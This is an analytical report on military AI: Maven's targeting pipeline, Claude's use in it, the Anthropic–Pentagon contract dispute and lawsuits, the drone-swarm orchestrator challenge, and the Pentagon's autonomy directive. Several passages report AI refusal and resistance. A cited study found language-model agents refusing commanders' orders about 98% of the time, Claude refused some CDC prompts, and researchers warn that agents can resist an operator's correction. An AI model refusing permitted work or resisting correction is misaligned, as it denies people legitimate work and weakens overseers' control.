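Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to the armed forces. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, which makes software for combining and analysing data, became the main industry partner. Every US combatant command uses the project's flagship product, Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Much of what outsiders know about how the system works comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The analysis draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

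In 2024, the command responsible for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into Maven. Targeting decisions can depend on drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents, which analysts used to collect from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

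Image-recognition models then search the pictures and video for objects of interest, and Maven draws a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. Analysts could not look at everything themselves; an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images. Analysts are still responsible for checking the labels, which they can do in the same interface.

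Maven shows the detections on a shared map, along with information about friendly forces and civilians. When a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares their distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one and orders the strike from the same screen, then watches the result through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them.

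Presumably a pilot or weapons crew still receives the order and carries it out, so a person may still be able to refuse after the user clicks. However, the demonstrations come from the system's owners, and wartime practice may differ.

### What the language model adds

An image-recognition model can mark forty trucks at a depot. An analyst could ask a language model in plain words how the traffic there has changed since last week and get a written summary. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

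Palantir connects Maven to language models through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024, it announced a partnership to bring Claude to classified networks, where Anthropic was the first leading AI company to deploy its models. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration using an invented scenario, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received proposed courses of action and advanced parts of the plan from the same window. Language models also do clerical work, such as helping staff search Maven's library of policies on sharing intelligence with allies.

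Public accounts leave a large gap between these demonstrations and the war. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays reports by the Washington Post and the Guardian that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons based on stocks and past performance, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. These reports describe Maven as a whole, so it is hard to tell which outputs came from Claude.

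Palantir's documents mention assistants equipped with "tools", but the public doesn't know which tools those assistants could call in wartime or whether any could prepare a strike order for a person to approve.

The military also used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The raid took place on 3 January 2026, though CSIS dates it to February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court's account of the dispute also gives the January date.

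### How fast Maven is

Most claims about Maven's speed go back to the same few figures, which measure different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | CSIS; The Decoder has "roughly 1,000" | Strikes by US forces with Maven's help |
| About 20 people matching a cell of more than 2,000 | A Georgetown University study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps | Staff needed for targeting in exercises in 2023 and 2024 |
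| Targeting five times faster with language models | An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, in Manson's book | Speed, by the official's own estimate |

CSIS calls the first figure a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But the number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and munitions are ready, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

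The second figure compares an exercise with the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, widely considered the most efficient in US history. Staff in an exercise don't face the confusion of a real invasion, but a hundredfold difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. The figure is poor evidence about Claude because most of the exercise series took place before Palantir announced that it would bring the model to classified networks.

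Only the third figure concerns language models directly, and it is the weakest of the three. The official said the fivefold gain came on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, targeting became 50 times faster, but no published measurement supports that.

None of the figures measures accuracy. If 1% of targets were wrong, a force that struck 100 targets a day would make one mistaken strike a day, and a force that struck 1,000 would make ten. The larger force would have to cut its error rate to 0.1% to make only one.

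### What the person decides

The US military says that humans make the final decisions, Fox News reported. In Maven, an analyst confirms that the object in the yellow box is labelled correctly, and someone chooses the target, picks the weapon and gives the order. A Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, also requires human judgement over the use of force. The time available partly determines how much judgement a person can exercise.

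- The first day had 24 × 60 = 1,440 minutes, or about 1.4 minutes per target for the whole force.
- If ten teams had worked around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target.
- If fifty teams had done so, each would have had about 72 minutes.

In 72 minutes, a team can look at the original images, check whether they are recent and search for signs of civilians, but in 14 minutes it can do only some of this. The average also combines very different cases, since a team may study a fixed building for weeks before a war and have only moments to decide on a moving vehicle.

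CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of judgement, because a user can move quickly between sensors that used to be on separate systems. If gathering data no longer takes 97% of an analyst's time, the analyst could spend the hours saved on checking. Commanders can also use those hours for more targets, and the tenfold increase on the first day suggests that they used much of the time that way.

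How Maven presents its results may matter as much as the time. A user who sees a target with a priority, a recommended weapon and a favourable legal assessment has little left to do except agree, whereas rejecting the target means finding a reason. David Leslie, an ethics professor at Queen Mary University of London who has watched demonstrations of military AI, warns of "cognitive off-loading", in which people can feel detached from a decision because a machine has done the thinking. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told the Washington Post that AI lets the military prepare targets at machine speed but "gets it wrong", so people have to check its output.

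A check is most useful when it uses evidence from outside the software. If Maven's record of a building's use is outdated, the label, the ranking and the legal assessment could all repeat the error, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it. The share of suggested targets that users reject would be useful evidence of how carefully they check them.

Early in the war, a missile hit a school in southern Iran. State media reported 165 deaths, many of them children, and the UN called the strike "a grave violation of humanitarian law". The school appeared to be near a military barracks. The Decoder reported in the first days of the war that international media had almost no access to the area, that nobody had independently verified the death toll, and that the US military was looking into the reports. It did not connect the strike to Maven. To determine whether AI played a part, investigators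 would need to know where the coordinates came from, what the system displayed about the building and what the people who approved the strike had checked.

### Anthropic's two limits

The fullest record of the dispute is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

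Anthropic gave practical reasons for both limits. It did not think Claude could reliably carry out autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Neither limit prevented Claude's use in Maven as long as people ordered the strikes. If the military had removed that human step, the limit on autonomous warfare would have applied, but it would have withheld permission only by contract. Anthropic had no setting in the model or the network to enforce it, and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

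### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services. The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules.

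Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

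Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

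By then the military was using Claude against Iran. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that commanders depended on the system so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Amodei had told them to stop.

### Whether a supplier can change a deployed model

Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company, possibly with hidden biases or a back door. He wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, which raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid.

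Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the company cannot access, alter or shut it down once it is on a military system. A new version of Claude is a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone may use it in operations. The version for national security customers has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Before the designation, Amodei had also confirmed that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The California court found that the government had offered no evidence against Anthropic's technical account and had moved away from its claim about a back door.

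The government's argument is stronger for future versions of Claude, because the military will want newer models and Anthropic decides how to train them. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court accepted this point, writing that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Training could make a future Claude refuse a lawful task, or do it badly, without any back door. In a milder case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Nobody appears to have intended harm, but the incident shows that a supplier's choices can obstruct a government's work.

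Testing reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it for any supplier's models, because testers can miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. The government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends that distrust on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it.

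Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. If his account is right, the objection has some force, because an officer facing an incoming missile has no time to call a supplier. But the Pentagon would have had to call only when it wanted to exceed that limit, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

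Having more than one supplier would help no matter which side is right. Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Blocked the ban and one designation while the case continued |
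| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

The difference is partly due to the wording of the laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Congress wrote it with attacks on military networks in mind. The 2018 law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law.

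The courts conflict on free speech. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. It noted that the Pentagon had not called Anthropic a risk during two years of work under usage limits, and that officials had kept discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, after the designation. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its views.

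The courts also disagreed on procedure. The California judge held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. The Washington majority thought the need for speed justified hearing the company afterwards, and considered any error harmless because Hegseth had since reviewed and rejected Anthropic's objections. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges had also stressed how unpredictable AI models are during the argument in May.

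Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion, not the open enforcement of a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That seems the most serious consequence of the ruling, because it weakens any limit a supplier tries to set on military use, including those based on what its model can safely do.

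### The position in December 2026

Replacing Claude took longer than planned. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quoted Stanley's estimate in March that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran. The Marine Corps announced that month that it would not use Claude in Maven. In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported Michael's estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean report based on the BBC. It had first aimed to stop by the end of August.

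Michael says Maven's users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster than either. He gave no test results, and he is not a neutral judge. But the replacement of Claude shows that a supplier that refuses does not keep language models out of targeting for long when competitors are ready to take its place.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. In the petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed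 rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's litigation record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California ruling has set aside one designation, but the one under the 2018 law remains in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. A victory for Anthropic would not by itself return Claude to Maven, since even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

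## Plain-language command of drones and combat vehicles

When a Maven user orders a strike, the order presumably goes to a pilot or weapons crew, who can refuse it. The Pentagon also wants software that sends a commander's orders straight to unmanned vehicles. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for such software. Its partners in the challenge are the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of small drones quickly.

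### One operator for many vehicles

A trained person usually has to steer each drone by remote control for all but the simplest tasks. Flying a hundred drones at once would take a hundred operators, about as many people as an infantry company. Ukrainian units work this way, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, but US commanders can't spare the troops.

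The Pentagon wants software that turns orders given by voice, text or touch into commands for a group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles from different makers. It calls this software an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, asks for plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". He also wants the human, whom he calls "the ethical decision maker", to understand at all times what the system is doing and why.

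Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) includes sample orders from the guidance for companies. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a slanting formation in which each boat follows behind and to the left of the one ahead. Another is to hold position and save batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The orchestrator would work out what each vehicle should do, and the vehicle's own autopilot or pretrained policy would steer it. A language model's slowness therefore matters less here than when models tried to balance a robot dog.

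Soldiers under stress talk faster than they type, and they want their hands and eyes free. But as Breaking Defense points out, AI handles speech worse than text, and battlefields are loud. At least one company, Primordial, says it has tested voice-operated drones in the field with Army special operators.

Coordinating the vehicles is a separate problem. The Navy's earlier SWARM trials put about a dozen autonomous boats through very simple manoeuvres, and the manoeuvres in its LOCUST trials were choreographed. Drone light shows also rely on routes programmed in advance. In a true swarm, the drones share information, adjust when some are lost, and don't depend on a central computer.

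### Six months of elimination rounds

Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days of hearing the result. The challenge then ran in stages called sprints over about six months. A company that failed a sprint was eliminated, and no company could join after the first. Emil Michael, who was also DIU's acting director, promised immediate follow-on contracts to companies that performed well.

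DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes five phases of the challenge. The first involves only software, later phases use real vehicles and add "target-related awareness and sharing", and the last covers what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination". A company willing to supply only speech translation could contribute to all five, but its partners would have to supply much more in the later phases.

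The outcome is only partly clear. On 19 November, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the orchestrator programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement says the evaluation looked for software that works with many kinds of vehicle and lets an operator assign them tasks, manage them and understand what they are doing.

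*NODA AI's Phil Duong On Building Mission Command For Autonomous Forces* (Forisha, 2026) reports that the start-up NODA AI won a $100 million Pentagon award for software that coordinates autonomous vehicles from several makers. The sum matches the whole prize fund, which suggests a connection, but the money could also come from a separate contract, because DIU had expected to make several awards.

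### Where the companies drew the line

Most of what outsiders know about the AI companies' roles comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg without giving their names.

| Company | Part in the challenge | Reported limit or reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supporting a bid led by Applied Intuition, a defence technology company | Only turns voice and other instructions into digital commands |
| Google | Advanced, then withdrew on 11 February | An internal ethics review came before the withdrawal |
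| SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI | Competing | Expected to work on the whole project |
| Anthropic | Submitted a proposal | Its military usage policy ruled out lethal autonomous warfare |

OpenAI's technology would not operate the drones, connect to their weapons or have authority over targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI would make sure any use of its tools followed its policies.

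Google's official reason for leaving the Pentagon's drone swarm contest differs from the one in its records, though both may be true. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites documents that refer to the ethics review, while Google blamed a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

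On the day Bloomberg reported the withdrawal, news also emerged of an agreement for Google to supply AI for classified work, so the company was not refusing military work in general. The Next Web quotes a clause in the agreement under which the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". That wording would allow its use in autonomous weapons if someone decided that the oversight was appropriate.

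Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, signed a 2015 open letter warning about autonomous weapons and has argued against making "new tools for killing people", but his companies took on the widest role of the four.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use. Anthropic evidently thought that at least some work on commanding drones was compatible with those limits. The Pentagon banned the company's products about a month after the application deadline.

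### Translating an order and carrying it out

OpenAI's position assumes that a model can translate an order without taking part in carrying it out. According to The Decoder, some defence officials similarly told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands but not control how drones behave.

This division of work suits the order to place boats 1 to 5 in a formation. The language model only has to identify the boats and the formation. Ordinary software can look up the spacing, check that the boats exist and reject any command that is not on a fixed list. The model can still make a mistake, because "one to five" sounds the same as "one, two, five" when spoken, and boats 3 and 4 might stay behind. If the software lists every boat by number on the commander's screen before any of them moves, the commander can catch the error.

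The order about Line Bravo is harder to translate because it doesn't specify what counts as a threat or what the vehicles should do when one crosses the line. If the model copies the word "threat" into its output, another program has to interpret it. If the model writes "any armed vehicle" instead, it has changed the order, and possibly what the drones attack. A strict translator would return the order to the commander for clarification.

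The orchestrator the Pentagon wants has to do more than translate orders. As Breaking Defense describes the task, the software must turn an order into a detailed plan for several vehicles and adapt the plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions.

OpenAI can keep to its limit because a partner's software can do the planning. The limit then determines which company supplies the planner, but the complete system still interprets orders and acts on its interpretation. The limit also provides some safety, because a model that can only choose from a fixed list of commands cannot invent a new kind of action, though it may still misinterpret an order. That protection depends on separate software enforcing the list, which Anthropic's limits in Maven did not have.

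A model that refuses an order is also doing more than translating it. Defense One (2026) cites a paper in which agents based on the best-known language models rejected military commanders' orders about 98% of the time. That figure is hard to square with the military's heavy use of Claude in Maven, so it probably depends on the kind of order and the version of the model. Still, a commander who says "hold position" needs to know whether the software will pass the order on. Developers can train models not to refuse, but the same training might also remove a refusal that would have prevented a mistake.

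The researchers Defense One interviewed worry more about errors that nobody notices. Unlike a drone that follows fixed waypoints, an agent can misunderstand an instruction. It can also resist an operator's correction. The researchers argue that current rules provide no way to detect or measure such failures.

Translating an order can be kept separate from acting on it only when the order names the vehicles, the place and the action. But a commander directing dozens of vehicles will want to give many orders that leave something to judgement.

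### Scout AI's truck

In a demonstration by Scout AI (2026), a start-up in Sunnyvale, California, AI agents carried out an order that ended in an explosion. The company published a film of it on 18 February and said the system ran on real hardware in central California, without scripted control or manual operation. The product is called the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, so Scout AI presumably had the Pentagon's challenge in mind.

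Scout AI describes a commander giving a high-level objective, which its system turned into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. TechSpot, drawing on Scout AI's interview with WIRED, reports that a large AI model planned the mission and assigned tasks to smaller models on the vehicles. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, which looked for the target, an empty truck. One flew to the truck and detonated an explosive charge. No person intervened during the attack.

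In the demonstration, several AI models turned a typed command into an explosion without a pilot, so the system had the connection, permission and ability needed for this task. A person decided to start the attack. The published outline does not show whether anyone could have stopped it partway or whether the system had limits the models could not change, though a test with live explosives would normally have both safeguards.

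One success is weak evidence of reliability. A company whose system worked only one time in twenty could still film a success if it tried often enough. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 95% of the time, testers would need 59 successes in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. That result would apply only to similar conditions. A test against an empty truck on a closed site does not show whether the system can find a hidden target or distinguish it from similar trucks with people in them.

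Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, thinks the US needs to bring AI into its defence systems to stay competitive, but he says it is hard to verify that such models are reliable and secure. TechSpot notes that related civilian models sometimes fail at much simpler tasks, such as online shopping. Security is a separate problem from reliability, because a model that passes every ordinary test may still fail when an enemy tries to mislead it, for instance by placing a false sign in view of a drone's camera.

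Scout AI's technology chief, Collin Otis, says the software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement and international law. The company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it would be ready to deploy.

Better evidence may come from the Army, which in August 2025 signed agreements worth about $15.5 million in total with Scout AI and two other companies (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). The companies were to fit their self-driving software to infantry vehicles, and soldiers were to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026. That evaluation concerns driving rather than strikes, but soldiers have less reason than the developer to overlook failures.

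### Who picks the target

In a Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026, one drone led three others that struck three imitation tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the official video says the leading drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

The two accounts are compatible if the operator marked the tanks and the drone then recognised them, but each gives a very different impression on its own. When a person marks a particular object, the main technical risk is that the drone loses track of it. If the person only describes the object, as in "the truck by the airfield", the software has to work out which truck fits the description and may pick the wrong one. Scout AI's system located its own target, so it made at least part of that decision.

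### When the link fails

An enemy can jam the radio link between an operator and a drone, and hills or buildings can block it. Under the challenge's guidance, the orchestrator must therefore work with an intermittent connection, and the software may eventually have to run without access to distant data centres. It would then lose access to the largest models and have to rely more on smaller ones on the vehicles.

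Jamming also interferes with human approval. If a drone needs a person's permission immediately before a strike, it cannot strike while the link is down. Commanders can accept that some attacks will fail, or they can give permission earlier, for example before launch. Early permission is based on what the commander knew at the time. If a bus parks beside the target ten minutes later, jamming may prevent anyone from calling off the attack.

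Stopping a drone remotely depends on the same link. A central halt such as OpenAI's could not stop a model running on a drone that no signal can reach. The drone needs a rule it can apply by itself, such as returning to base or landing after a set time without contact. None of these rules is safe everywhere. If a drone lands, whoever finds it may get its explosives. If it flies home, it has to navigate, possibly while someone is also jamming its satellite navigation.

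An operator may not realise that the link has failed. A screen might show a drone circling a point when the last signal arrived four minutes ago. At 20 metres per second, the drone could have flown 4,800 metres since then. Under the guidance, companies should show operators realistic information about communications and about what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". A symbol that fades as its information ages would help if the operator has time to look at it.

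The time an operator has for each decision shrinks as the fleet grows. With 20 vehicles that each need one decision every ten minutes, an operator has 600 ÷ 20 = 30 seconds per decision. With 100 vehicles, the operator has six seconds. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that a related Pentagon programme requested proposals for controlling a swarm with "minimal operator intervention" while keeping it under "meaningful human command". Both are possible if the operator makes a few important decisions and leaves the rest to the software. But someone must decide beforehand which decisions are important, and the software must recognise them when they arise.

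### Testing a mixed fleet

The sprints test whether a company's software can complete set tasks. Troops cannot rely on it until someone also finds out how often it fails and what happens when it does, and the six-month schedule left little time for that.

Software that works with any vehicle is particularly hard to test, because problems can arise from how vehicles are combined. An aircraft that circles safely above a robot boat may be too fast to escort a slower ground vehicle. With ten types of vehicle there are 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, before testers vary the weather, the jamming or the orders. Testers can check each vehicle's connection to the orchestrator separately and then try the groups that commanders expect to use, but soldiers in combat will improvise others.

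Suitable test sites are also limited. Jamming can disrupt civilian radio and navigation, and testing explosives requires a lot of empty land. The Defense Contract Management Agency reports that Major Christopher Vorgert of the test force at Edwards Air Force Base, speaking at a drone event there, called testing small drones and the systems that counter them "a huge challenge". He said it requires many ranges and test experts.

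Test results for one version of a language model may not hold for the next, so testers can replay a large set of recorded orders after each update. This costs little because no vehicle has to move. Some field tests would also have to be repeated, because replays don't test how the vehicles will respond to a new plan. The legal review of a weapon is a further step that also requires evidence from tests.

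### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is creating a headquarters to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and set up a team called Project Agincourt to build it. Max Strasiser, the team's chief operating officer, also spoke for the orchestrator programme in the November announcement, saying it puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations".

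*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the team's timetable from a memo of 30 November.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
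| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

The new command could make testing easier if it gives the services one set of requirements and shared ranges. It could also put pressure on testers, because its mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces "rapidly". Scout AI estimates that its system needs at least another year of development, so it would be ready in February 2027 at the earliest, eight months before the command is due to begin operating.

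Congress must pass a law to create a permanent command of this kind. Vincent reports that the memo also plans for a delay in Congress, in which case the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

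## Rules on human judgement in weapons and nuclear launch

Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012, governs how far a weapon may act by itself and covers the forces that Autonomous Warfare Command will build. Governments have argued over an international rule at the UN in Geneva for more than ten years, and several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of any launch. These limits mostly concern the last steps of an attack, but language models have so far done more at the earlier steps, helping to find targets and advise commanders.

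### What the directive covers

The US Department of Defense published the current version of its policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. The policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it, as long as it can attack without further input. The definition does not mention AI, so an old missile battery that follows fixed rules can meet it.

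A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that an operator has selected. These can be individual targets or a particular group, such as the six tanks now crossing a bridge, and the weapon may work out which tank to hit first. If the operator specifies only a class of target, such as any tank of a certain model, the weapon makes the selection.

The directive does not cover cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. It also binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in US drone strikes abroad.

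### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the Pentagon kept this wording in the 2023 revision and that US diplomats have relied on it at the UN. The Arms Control Association observed that neither version defines "appropriate".

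The rule does not require a person to approve each strike. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), broader human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may be enough. An officer might send a drone to search an area of desert for half an hour, knowing that only enemy vehicles are there. That could count as appropriate judgement even if the officer never sees the vehicle the drone destroys.

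There is a practical case for this flexibility. Suppose a ship detects 20 missiles 15 km away, all flying at 300 metres per second.

- The missiles arrive in 15,000 ÷ 300 = 50 seconds.
- An operator who had to approve each interception would have 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 seconds per missile.

Requiring separate approvals would make the defence almost useless. But the flexible wording gives testers few criteria for judging a weapon, and two officials could both read it correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same design.

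Other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch functions off. The Pentagon must also test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to jam or deceive it. The directive allows some risk to remain, since it requires unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels" but doesn't give a number.

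### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means making it available for operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

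In the first review, the officials examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. By the second, the developers must have test results, trained operators and a full legal review. They must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

A prototype can be quite advanced before the first review. For smaller programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and tests and experiments do not count as fielding. A company could therefore show an autonomous weapon striking a truck on a test range before any of the three officials had to approve it.

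An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change beyond what the earlier approval covered. This rule is hard to apply to weapons that use language models, because a new version of the model may seem like a minor change but still alter how it interprets an order.

Four kinds of use need no senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously.
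- Weapons that defend bases or crewed craft against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people.
- Weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, under the same two conditions.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the four reviewing officials asks for it. The waiver does not cover the rule on human judgement, the testing requirements or the separate duty to carry out a legal review. But the provision does not define urgency or set a time limit, so a waiver granted at the start of a war could last as long as the war did.

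The directive therefore sets a procedure rather than banning weapons. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, an official told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

### The update ordered in June 2026

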